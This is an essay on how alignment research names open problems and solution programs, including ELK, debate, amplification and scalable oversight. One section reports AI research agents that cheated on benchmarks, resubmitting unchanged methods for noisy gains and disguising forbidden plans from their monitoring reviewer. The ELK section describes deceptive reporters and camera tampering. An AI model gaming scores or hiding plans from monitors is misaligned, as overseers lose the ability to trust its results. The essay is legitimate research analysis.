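# Named Open Problems and Named Solution Programs in Alignment Research

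## What a named problem is, and what a named solution program is

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. Researchers in the field name both the problems they want solved and the methods they hope will solve them. Paul Christiano has helped name one of each. The method is iterated amplification, which he worked on at OpenAI. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed training a system on questions too hard for a person to judge by combining answers to easier ones. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) announced the method as "an AI safety technique". The problem is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which Christiano worked on later at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and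 Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what a camera will show and that in some sense knows when someone has tampered with the camera. The problem is how to train that model to report what it knows. The report gives no solution, and much of it goes through strategies that fail.

A named problem and a named solution program differ in what a newcomer has to believe to work on them. A researcher who thinks that amplification is a dead end has little reason to join the work on iterated amplification, a solution program, but can work on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) without changing that view. The wording of the names doesn't show this difference, because both sound like activities.

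This matters more in alignment than in an older field, where newcomers find problems that everyone recognises and rough agreement on what would solve them. Alignment researchers have had little of either. In *Open Problems Create Paradigms*, an essay on how new fields form, John Wentworth imagines asking fifty researchers whether a proposed solution to embedded agency (how to describe an agent that is part of the world it acts on) really solved it. He guesses that they would not all agree. This is a thought experiment, but the recorded disagreements are at least as deep. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment groups, thought that Christiano's approaches only obscured the core difficulties of alignment, while he was not yet convinced that there was a deep core difficulty. In 2025, Anthropic's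 Alignment Science blog described AI researchers who wanted to reduce catastrophic risk but struggled to identify technical work that developers would find useful.

Anthropic asked its own team to write up "open problems or research directions". Wentworth goes further and uses the label "open problems" for research agendas, open problems, project proposals and challenges, because he thinks they all serve the same purpose for a young field. They may, but people who take up an agenda usually take up a method with it, and the single label hides that.

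A *named problem* is a question or difficulty that has its own name and is not tied to any one method of solving it. A *solution program* is a named line of work that commits its members to one proposed way of solving a problem. The *originator* is the person or group that coined the name and first set out the problem or program. Others may have noticed the difficulty earlier. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote in the ELK report that many researchers had called out similar problems over the previous ten years, under names such as "the pointers problem" and "ontology identification". An *outside contributor* is someone working on the problem or program whom the originator does not employ, did not train and has not written with. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, and not at ARC, but she counts as an originator of ELK because she co-wrote the report. An *acceptance test* is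 the rule for judging whether a proposed solution has succeeded.

### Three questions

Given a name, three questions help to place it:

1. If the favoured method fails, does the name still refer to live work?
2. Can two people with rival methods both work under it?
3. Can someone other than the originator declare success?

Three yeses would make a pure problem and three noes a pure program. Hardly any real name is so obliging.

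ELK fits the description of a named problem well in two respects. It remains a problem when a method fails, and rival methods can address it. Its originators work by having one side propose a training strategy and the other describe a possible world in which it fails, so they assume from the start that methods will fail. The rival methods they considered included two of Christiano's earlier proposals, amplification and debate. Christiano and colleagues concluded that neither would be enough for ELK, even if every other objection to them could be met. That conclusion would make little sense unless the problem were separate from the methods.

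Debate is a clear example of a program. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue before a human judge. If it turned out that people cannot identify the truth by listening to such arguments, there would be no work left to do on debate. A program ends only when the idea common to all its versions fails, so it can survive the failure of one version. One known weakness of debate is the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater hides a flaw so well that even an honest opponent cannot find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) responds with a revised protocol, and work on debate continues.

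Amplification and debate are rival programs. Christiano and colleagues described debate in 2018 as "another possible approach" to the task that amplification was for. In amplification, an independent copy of the system answers each subquestion, whereas in debate, a debater with a side to defend answers it. Someone who prefers amplification can run an experiment to find evidence against debate, but would not call that working on debate.

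ELK's test for success is closer to private and debate's is closer to public, the reverse of what the definitions above suggest. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) said its goal for ELK was a training strategy "for which we can't think of any counterexamples, despite trying hard", so ARC decides whether the goal has been met. When it offered money for proposals, ARC warned in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that it would award prizes at its own discretion and that the rules "aren't fully precise".

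People who had no part in inventing debate have measured how well it works, without needing its inventors to interpret the results. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites three sets of experiments, with human and language-model judges, that compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer. When the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate.

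Outsiders still cannot declare debate a success, because they do not agree on what to measure. The experiments just mentioned measured the judge's accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate gives a weak judge better labels for training a stronger model, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies whether a model in training learns to exploit its judge. A survey of agent safety, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), still rates the evidence for debate as primarily theoretical. Irving and colleagues had left open both an empirical question, about people and tasks, and a theoretical one, about what alignment means. Experiments can settle much of the empirical question, but it is hard to see what experiment would settle the theoretical one.

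One way to take the originator out of the judging would be to restate each problem as a proposition that a computer can check. *The open problems of the AI alignment field and their cruxes*, a forum post, attempts this with an AI agent and Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. A commenter who read the code for the debate example found trivial inequalities between integers, with variable names borrowed from debate. This is one amateur attempt, and a better one may come, but it illustrates how easily a precise statement can fail to capture the intended problem.

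So the first two questions distinguish problems from programs. The question about declaring success shows how public the acceptance test is, which varies among both problems and programs.

### Names that fit neither kind neatly

"Corrigibility" names a property that people want an AI system to have. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, an outsider's guide, describes a corrigible agent as one that always leaves people in power in some way, even when disempowering them would serve their own long-term goals. Christiano hoped to achieve this by training systems to take only actions that their overseer would approve of. Corrigibility resembles a problem in that it would be just as desirable if this approach failed, and someone could pursue it under the same name with a quite different technique. But the guide calls corrigibility "a fuzzy concept"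 with no clear formal definition, and warns that people outside Christiano's agenda may use the word differently. Until it has a clear definition, nobody, including the originator, can declare success.

"Weak-to-strong generalization" is a more awkward case, because three things went out under one name in 2023. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI posed a problem (how can a weak supervisor bring out the full abilities of a stronger model?), built an experimental setup for it (train a strong model on labels from a weaker one) and supplied a score. If the weak model's accuracy is *w*, the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak labels is *s*, and its accuracy after training on correct labels is *c*, the score is

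$$\frac{s-w}{c-w}$$

A score of 1 means that the strong model did as well with the weak labels as it would have with correct ones, and a score of 0 means that it did no better than its teacher. Anyone with the models and the data can compute the score.

Several groups have proposed rival methods for weak-to-strong generalization. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2024) combines several weak supervisors token by token into a stronger one. Its funding came from American defence and science agencies and from faculty fellowships at companies such as Adobe and JP Morgan, and its bibliography lists other groups' variants: one for vision models, one that uses a mixture of experts, and one that is purely theoretical. Weak-to-strong generalization is a problem with a public test for these groups, who all accept that a weaker supervisor's labels are what to study. Researchers who would rather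 have two models argue work on debate instead. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* therefore lists weak-to-strong generalization alongside amplification and debate, as one of several bets on how people might supervise strong systems.

The proposals on that list are for "scalable oversight", the name that has spread most widely. It began as one of five research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which calls it "scalable supervision" in the abstract and "scalable oversight" in the body. The paper's example is a cleaning robot that should throw out stray candy wrappers but keep stray cellphones. The robot can ask people whether they have lost anything, but not very often, so the difficulty in 2016 was that people could check only occasionally.

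Six years later, the difficulty was the checker's ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined scalable oversight as "the problem of supervising systems that potentially outperform us" on most of the skills a task needs. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines it as an ability and calls it an open problem in the next sentence.

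By 2024 people were also using "scalable oversight" to name a family of methods. The clearest sign is in *Safetywashing* (2024), which lists intuitive arguments for and against research on scalable oversight under a heading that calls them dubious. One argument against is that other methods, such as anomaly detectors or lie detectors for AI, could replace it. This makes sense only if scalable oversight is itself a set of methods. Under Bowman's definition, a working lie detector for a system more capable than its supervisors would be progress on the problem, and perhaps a large part of a solution. The older sense is still in use in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which introduces the term as the question of how to supervise systems whose capabilities may exceed the evaluator's.

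Problem and program are therefore better thought of as two ends of a range, and usage can move a name along it. ELK has begun to shift toward the program end too. In July 2022, Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a popular blog's account of the contest, introduced it as "a technical report / contest / paradigm". *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) extends what it calls the ELK "approach for scalable oversight", which turns one problem into a method for another. This likely happens because people publish methods, and after enough papers readers associate the name with those methods. A program name can also cover more than its method. Christiano opened *Iterated Amplification*, a series of posts, with a statement of the problem, and wrote that the intuitions behind the scheme might matter more than the scheme itself.

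### The claim in three parts

The claim to examine is that outsiders contribute under problem names, while program names tie the credit to the originator. Christiano is a good test case because he helped originate amplification, debate and ELK. Differences in how people took them up are therefore hard to attribute to who proposed them, although he was better known in 2021 than in 2018. The claim has three parts, any of which could be true without the others.

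Outside contributors should find it easier to start on a named problem, since they can use whatever method they already know. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped so, writing that "many people could potentially contribute to solving ELK". *ARC's first technical report* invited questions, however basic, so that readers could start doing such research themselves, and also said that ARC was hiring. One entrant, in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, thought the contest was mainly for finding recruits, and expected most people to spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules. The contest also offered prize money, so any outsiders who joined may have come more for the money or the prospect of a job than because the problem had a name.

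Another part of the distinction is that problems, unlike programs, come with an acceptance test that outsiders can apply. ELK and debate are evidence against this as a general rule. It may still be true that a problem can have a public test if its originator writes one, as the score for weak-to-strong generalization suggests.

The last part is credit, where the names do seem to have the expected effect, at least at first. The guide to amplification has "Paul Christiano's" in its title. Its author, a summer fellow with no background in machine learning, spent about four weeks on it because people outside the work were often confused about the agenda, and then included Christiano's corrections in the text. Anyone who improves amplification is therefore improving something that readers already think of as his. With a problem, different people can get credit for posing it and for solving it,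 but the credit for posing it can be just as firmly tied to one person. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a page by EleutherAI, a research group that took up the problem on its own initiative, says that Christiano and ARC identified it and omits the people whom ARC's own report had named as identifying it earlier.

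## What a problem statement must supply before strangers can work on it

Strangers need more than a problem's name to start working on it. When EleutherAI took up ELK on its own initiative, it could work from ARC's long report, which included the camera example, the failed strategies and the stated goal. In his essay *Open Problems Create Paradigms*, John Wentworth tried to work out what must accompany the name in general. He posted it in November 2020 on LessWrong, a forum that carries a lot of alignment research, and gave at least half the credit for the idea to Ruby, who worked on the forum.

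Wentworth argues that an open problem defines what would count as a solution, provides context, gives newcomers somewhere to start, and gives status to whoever solves it. A young field that gets all four has the beginnings of a paradigm, by which he means shared problems and shared standards for solving them.

### Wentworth's premises

Wentworth's requirement that an open problem define a problem sounds obvious, as he admits, but it is demanding. Anyone who understands the statement must be able to recognise a solution without an appointed judge. His thought experiment with fifty researchers is a way to check whether a problem meets this requirement. In his view, embedded agency did not, though he thought a series of posts explaining the problem had brought agreement much closer. ELK met it only in part, because ARC was the appointed judge.

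Context covers why the problem is worth solving and why it is hard. Wentworth ties this to the definition, since people choose a definition because they expect a solution to be useful. If solving a slightly different problem would clearly be less useful, that is an argument for the definition they chose. Context also provides starting points, because a newcomer who knows which existing techniques apply and why they fall short knows what to try to improve.

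Solving a problem earns status only when its importance and difficulty are common knowledge, meaning that people know about them and know that others do too. Somebody therefore has to explain the difficulty in terms that many people can follow. Wentworth sees a bias here in his own scheme, because problems that are easy to explain will reach more people and carry more status than more valuable problems that take longer to explain. (David Hilbert, by contrast, counted ease of explanation among the merits of a mathematical problem.) As a remedy, Wentworth suggests a framework for identifying important problems and recognising their solutions, which people could trust without understanding each problem. He gives no example, but a public score might be one, since anyone can read a leaderboard. ARC's scored contest of 2026 had that advantage.

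This argument depends mostly on the problem's definition. If nobody can tell when someone has solved the problem, nobody can be recognized for solving it, even if the problem is well known.

Context may be the hardest part to supply. In the comments on *Open Problems Create Paradigms*, Ruby described a LessWrong feature for posting open questions. The hope was that full-time researchers at places such as MIRI and AI Impacts would post parts of their work, and that strangers would spend weeks on them and return with answers, but this didn't happen. Ruby thought this was largely because the questions required too much context. At best, the asker had to explain a large part of a current project, and at worst, the answerer had to study for months or years first. This is one person's explanation of a failure on his own site, and the lack of pay probably contributed too, but it is based on a real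 attempt to get strangers to work on open problems.

Ruby's proposed fix was to bundle questions into research agendas that share context, a sense of what answers look like, and "presumed methods". The methods matter for comparing problems with programs because the easiest way to explain a problem is often to explain how people are already working on it, and a reader who accepts that explanation has accepted some of the method.

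LessWrong's *Open Problems*, the forum's index of posts on the subject, gives a rough idea of what gets a response. In 2018 Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that performs a task could contain a hidden optimiser with aims of its own, and the post drew 70 comments. A 2021 question about how to measure the alignment of two players in a simple game drew 59. Neel Nanda's introduction to 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, got more upvotes than either but no comments. Readers seem more likely to comment on a question than on a list, even when they upvote the list. But two lists from 2011 and 2012 drew 42 and 104 comments, and comments are a poor measure of research.

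One commenter on Wentworth's essay, who had regularly formulated open problems, said that people gain status by solving problems but not by posing them, unless they already have status. Established researchers are busy with their own work, and unknown ones get no feedback. If that is right, most named problems will come from people who were already well known.

### Five published lists

The lists of problems that alignment researchers have published since 2016 are a fair test of Wentworth's account, because the researchers wanted strangers to take up the work. Amodei and colleagues offered problems "ready for experimentation today". *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) was written mainly for junior researchers and people new to the area. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and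 colleagues, 2025) surveys one subfield. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) covers work that the company wanted to see but mostly lacked the capacity to do. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, offered funding for work on its questions through the Alignment Project.

| List | How many problems | Acceptance tests | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
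| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) | 5 | None, but suggested experiments for each | Many citations; simulated test environments for at least one problem |
| *Foundational Challenges* (2024) | 18 challenges, with over 200 questions | None | Citations in later surveys |
| *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) | Three groups, with no total | None, but a definition of what understanding a network means | Authors from more than fifteen institutions, before publication |
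| Anthropic's directions (2025) | Five themes and a miscellany | Few; weak-to-strong generalization has one | Follow-up by Anthropic's own researchers |
| The Alignment Project (2025–26) | 2 priority questions, with a broad agenda behind them | None; reviewers judge proposals, not solutions | Over 800 applications and 60 grants |

Almost none of the problem statements include an acceptance test. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) comes closest, in its section on scalable oversight. It describes a learning agent that sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but is scored on the reward from all of them. The baseline is an agent that ignores the unlabelled attempts, and the ideal is one that learns almost as fast as if it had seen every reward. The paper offers this test as a suggestion, without fixed tasks or a formula. Seven years later, "Weak-to-Strong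 Generalization" (Burns et al., 2023) turned a floor, a ceiling and a measurement in between into a score.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes a loosely specified experiment on side effects. An agent has to move a block through a room full of vases, placed differently each time, and the experiment tests whether it learns to avoid them without being told to. Success would be encouraging, but the eventual goal is for the agent's caution to carry over to completely new applications, and the paper doesn't propose a way to decide when it has.

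Anwar and colleagues provide plenty of context and starting points. They assume only what a first-year graduate student in machine learning would know, and each challenge can be read on its own. Each of their 200-odd questions is about the size of a dissertation, but they call the questions "fairly open-ended", so examiners would have to judge whether a dissertation had answered its question. Sharkey and colleagues define success in general terms. They say that understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Prediction could become a test if someone fixed the inputs and the required accuracy, but almost any useful result would count as achieving a practical goal. Anthropic described its list as a "tasting menu" and conceded that many of its questions about evaluating alignment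 were vague or ill-defined.

Citations show that a name has spread, but not that anyone has worked on the problem. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls *Concrete Problems* a landmark paper and discusses each of its five problems. It also describes AI Safety Gridworlds, a suite of simulated environments in which one task is to reach a destination without changing the surroundings irreversibly. A test environment is better evidence of work, because someone had to decide what avoiding a side effect would look like on a grid. The clearest follow-up to Anthropic's list is progress on one of its problems, but it came from inside the company, not from strangers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents to work on weak-to-strong generalization, one of the listed directions, and reported that the agents outperformed human researchers.

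The Alignment Project has the strongest uptake figures. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists its priority questions as how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. These questions don't show what a solution would look like. UK AISI's *How to apply* states that the project launched on 30 July 2025, with a deadline of 10 September. In those six weeks, UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60 projects in fields including mathematics, learning theory and economics.

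Grants of up to £1 million are an obvious reason for the turnout. The fund began at £15 million, which Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had put into technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. The breadth of the agenda probably helped too. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short forum post, called it surprisingly theoretical and broad, with room for information theory, game theory and cognitive science. The project is a partial counterexample to Wentworth, because it drew many strangers to a problem that would fail his test with the fifty researchers. But they only had to persuade a panel that their plans were relevant and feasible, which is much easier than solving a problem.

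The second round is in doubt. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a government announcement from February 2026, reported that the fund totalled £27 million and that its 60 projects spanned eight countries, and promised another round that summer. By August, UK AISI thought a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grants.

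### Sorting the field under thirteen problems

Counting research agendas by problem also shows which problems attract work. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) sorts agendas, many of them solution programs, under thirteen problems they might help with. It lists 29 under the problem that goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations, 26 under the danger that a superintelligence could fool its human supervisors, and 24 under value specification, the difficulty of writing down what people want. The fourth-largest group, with 13 agendas, concerns software supervisors that an AI could hack. Corrigibility has 6, and there are none under the problem that any plan big enough to prevent an AI catastrophe may be too complex for people to check.

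An agenda can appear under more than one problem, so the counts add up to 128 placements, not 128 agendas. The three largest groups account for over 60% of the placements. Unlike a plain list, the counts show a newcomer which problems already have colleagues and rival methods to learn from, and which have almost nobody working on them.

It is easy to read too much into the counts. A one-person project counts as much as a large laboratory's team, and an agenda can stay in a row for years without making progress on the problem. A newcomer would want to know whether a zero means that other researchers have neglected the problem, don't believe in it, or believe in it but can't think how to begin.

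The reviewers also sort the work by their own judgement, and the people who did the work may disagree. In *All of Alex_Altair's Comments + Replies*, Alex_Altair posted corrections to his entry in an earlier edition. He objected to the problem it had listed his work under. He also asked for his group's new name, Dovetail, to appear because people might search for it, so the index of problems partly serves as an index of program names too.

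The thirteen problems come from "A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them", which the researcher davidad published in August 2023. The list gave davidad's reasons for one program, and the grid now uses the problems as row headings for everybody's programs. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety calls the problems "noncanonical" and the product of one particular view of the field.

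### Measurable targets and automated researchers

If a good definition is what lets strangers contribute, then problems whose solutions a computer can score should be open even to contributors who know nobody in the field and have no interest in status. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave such problems to AI agents in their study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures with public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request) and reward hacking, one of the five problems on the 2016 list. They contrasted these with ELK and scalable oversight, where success is hard to measure.

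The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each failure, four of them first surveyed the literature. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model. The agents shared their findings and code and could see a leaderboard. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the benchmarks, and another copy of Claude read their code to enforce this.

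For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If the untrained model scores *b*, the trained model scores *s* and a perfect score is 1, the share is

$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark (the *n*th root of the product of *n* shares). A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an arithmetic mean of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents could not score well by neglecting one benchmark. The scorer also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

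Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on this measure, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen with the help of that benchmark worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in Petri, an automated audit that holds adversarial conversations with a model.

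Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had published a paper on at least one of the failures. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the methods of six human researchers closed 20%.

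Those two figures make the contest look more lopsided than it was. The humans submitted one idea and never saw its results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck alone would raise it. On deception, the best automated method did about 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues decline to treat the contest as a direct comparison. They take it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

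Some side experiments bear on Wentworth's premises. When the researchers removed the literature survey from the work on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. When the agents could no longer read each other's results, it fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition had a single run, so these results are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that context and starting points help even a contributor with a perfectly clear target. However, starting the agents from a human researcher's idea made no difference across 30 runs with such an idea and 30 without.

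The definition had to be good as well as measurable, because agents that optimised a single benchmark produced methods that did not generalise. Strangers can also game a test that they can run. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score from noise. In others, agents built training data in the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

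The study had no comparison group of failures without benchmarks, so it can't establish how much of the agents' success was due to the measurable target. The agents also weren't outside contributors in any ordinary sense, since a team at Anthropic built and ran them. The benchmarks are a better example of outside work, because many other groups had made them and Chen's team could use them without asking. The paper's revised title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", which fairly describes the problems the result covers.

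### Objections

An immature field may be unable to state its problems yet. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought that a paradigm begins with an achievement striking enough to draw people away from rival schools and open-ended enough to leave them something to do. Ruby quoted him in the comments on *Open Problems Create Paradigms* and concluded that good writing and a wide audience would not be enough to create a paradigm. Another commenter said that paradigms come from solutions rather than statements of problems. Even a solution may not be enough. The same commenter thought that logical induction, a method from MIRI for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, solved an important open problem but led to little else.

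To reverse-engineer a neural network, mechanistic interpretability researchers must first divide it into parts. Sharkey and colleagues list the obvious candidates and their flaws. Single neurons respond to several unrelated things, as do attention heads, the components that move information between words. Some representations may be spread over many layers. Until researchers agree on what a part is, they can't agree that someone has described the parts correctly, so a central problem of the field has no acceptance test, and rewording the problem would not supply one.

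The objection is weaker than it seems. The commenter who credited solutions also granted that the right setup for a new paradigm is a problem that everyone thinks is important and whose solution the community could verify. Wentworth's proposal is therefore still a necessary step, though not a full recipe. Problems within a field also mature at different rates. Sycophancy has benchmarks, while researchers still disagree about what would count as a solution to embedded agency, and people working on one have no reason to wait for the other.

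A harder worry is that a problem statement can build in an assumption that other researchers reject. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by which part of a system's design had gone wrong, which leaves no obvious place for harm that begins outside the design, such as in the choice to use the system at all. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems to real cases and looked for what the existing frameworks failed to address. Researchers who worry mainly about superintelligence could object for a different reason, because Amodei and colleagues thought in 2016 that invoking such scenarios was unnecessary and led to speculation. In the Shallow Review's grid, the row for corrigibility reads "Corrigibility is anti-natural". Researchers who expect ordinary training to produce corrigible systems must either be listed under a claim they think is false or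 be left out of the grid.

The usual reply is that any statement assumes something, and that writing the assumption down gives critics a target. *Revisited*, for example, makes its criticism using definitions that the original supplied. The reply is weaker for benchmarks, because a score doesn't show the assumptions built into the scoring program. In the August study, 98% of the methods that the agents tried on sycophancy were versions of one published technique. Agents like these will improve whatever the benchmarks measure, and they aren't instructed to consider whether it is the right thing to measure.

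Work also drifts toward tractable problems, and Wentworth's worry about easily explained problems is a special case of this. The drift starts with the people who write the lists, because they select for tractability. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that were ready for experiments, Anwar and colleagues gave priority to challenges that were "unambiguous" and "prime for research", and Chen and colleagues needed benchmarks. These choices are all sensible, but together they consistently steer newcomers away from the same less tractable problems.

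Chen and colleagues expect this to get worse in two ways. Failures that are new or very rare have no benchmarks, so automated researchers have nothing to improve. Other failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, which makes each experiment slow. Progress on alignment could then fall behind progress on capabilities. They propose making these problems tractable, for instance with a tool that turns a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. *Can we safely automate alignment research* similarly defends starting with measurable work, on the grounds that automated researchers could do a huge amount of the testing and improvement that methods such as scalable oversight need, and those methods could then help to judge research that is harder to check.

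This defence assumes that the measurable problem differs from the hard one only in degree, which is doubtful for ELK. In the August study, deception means that a model under pressure asserts something it privately knows to be false. A benchmark can score that only if its makers have an independent way to find out what the model knows, and ELK is the problem of what to do when they have no such way.

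## The eliciting latent knowledge problem and its 2022 contest

Christiano and colleagues explain ELK with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. It has a camera and a huge number of traps and other controls that can work together in complicated ways. The owner can watch the room through the camera but can't operate the controls well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI system operates them.

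### The predictor and the reporter

The system includes a *predictor*, which takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, another model learns to predict their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video will get a high rating. People can follow some of these sequences, but many are too complicated. One sequence might drop the thief through a trapdoor, while another might let the thief leave with the diamond while the camera shows a picture of it. If the two predicted videos look the same, they will get the same rating.

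The owner could add more cameras, but a sufficiently sophisticated plan from the security system might fool those as well. Christiano and colleagues wanted to use information already present in the predictor's calculations. A predictor can hardly forecast that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief covers the lens unless something in those calculations corresponds to the covered lens.

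The starting point is a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Nobody can train the reporter on the hard cases, because nobody knows the right answers. The natural approach is to train it on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope it still answers honestly in the hard ones.

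Two different reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into terms people use. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the direct translator searches those points for the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the videos and the actions, and answers with what it predicts a person who saw them would believe.

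The table shows both reporters in four cases. In the training cases, a weak AI operates the vault, so people can see what happened and label it correctly.

| Case | Is the diamond there? | What a person would say | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the vault stops the thief | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: the thief escapes in full view | No | No | No | No |
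| Training: clumsy tampering with the camera | No | No | No | No |
| Later use: undetectable tampering | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Both reporters match every training label, so the training data can't be used to distinguish them. They disagree only in the last row, which comes after training. If the labels contained occasional mistakes, the human simulator would score better than the direct translator because it would reproduce those mistakes.

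One remedy is better data, with cases that the human simulator gets wrong. Another is a *regulariser*, which adds a penalty for some feature of how the reporter works, whatever answers it gives. For a reporter *r*, training then minimises

$$\text{error}(r)+\text{penalty}(r)$$

If the two reporters make equally few errors, training will favour the one with the smaller penalty. The builder of such a strategy therefore needs a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

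### The builder-breaker method

ARC tests ideas of this kind on paper. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a possible world where it might fail, including how the predictor works there. The builder explains what an honest reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a dishonest one that training could produce instead. The builder can then argue that the breaker's world contradicts itself, or that training would find the honest reporter after all. The breaker needs another world if that argument succeeds, and the builder needs another strategy if it fails.

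In most of the report's worlds, the predictor and the person each reason with a *Bayes net*, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Given the values of some variables, such as those for the video, one can calculate how likely each value of the others is. Christiano and colleagues don't expect a real neural network to be this tidy. But a predictor could work this way, and they thought it would be odd for a strategy to work on messy models and fail on a neat one.

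A counterexample must be a clear-cut case in which the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of knowledge, so they relied on cases that nobody would dispute, such as a model that plans to replace the diamond with a fake and then denies that the diamond has gone. A strategy must also use only a little more computing than training the predictor alone. One commenter on the Alignment Research Center's contest announcement suggested rewarding the AI for thinking in human concepts. The reply was that such an AI might predict less well and lose out to an unrestricted rival.

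In some of the report's rounds, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the watcher considers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the watcher then gets the label wrong, as the builder intended. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred. This reporter passes every test that a human operator can set, but still fails when the AI uses a trick that depends on physics nobody knows.

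The builder can then extend human knowledge with AI assistants, through methods such as amplification and debate. Christiano and colleagues assume that the assistants are honest and do the research as well as they can. Their counterexample is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors, may acquire some knowledge with less compute than any research that people can follow. A network that predicts how proteins fold might take much less compute to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. With a fixed amount of compute, the predictor may therefore contain knowledge that even assisted people lack, and a reporter that simulates those people will leave it out.

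A penalty on complexity looks more promising but can fail when the predictor is large. It looks promising because the human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only something like a dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, and the model of human reasoning doesn't. Let the human simulator have fixed complexity *H*, and the direct translator for a predictor of size *n* have complexity *T(n)*. Nothing obvious limits *T(n)*, so the breaker can describe a predictor large enough that *T(n)* exceeds *H*, and the penalty then selects the human simulator.

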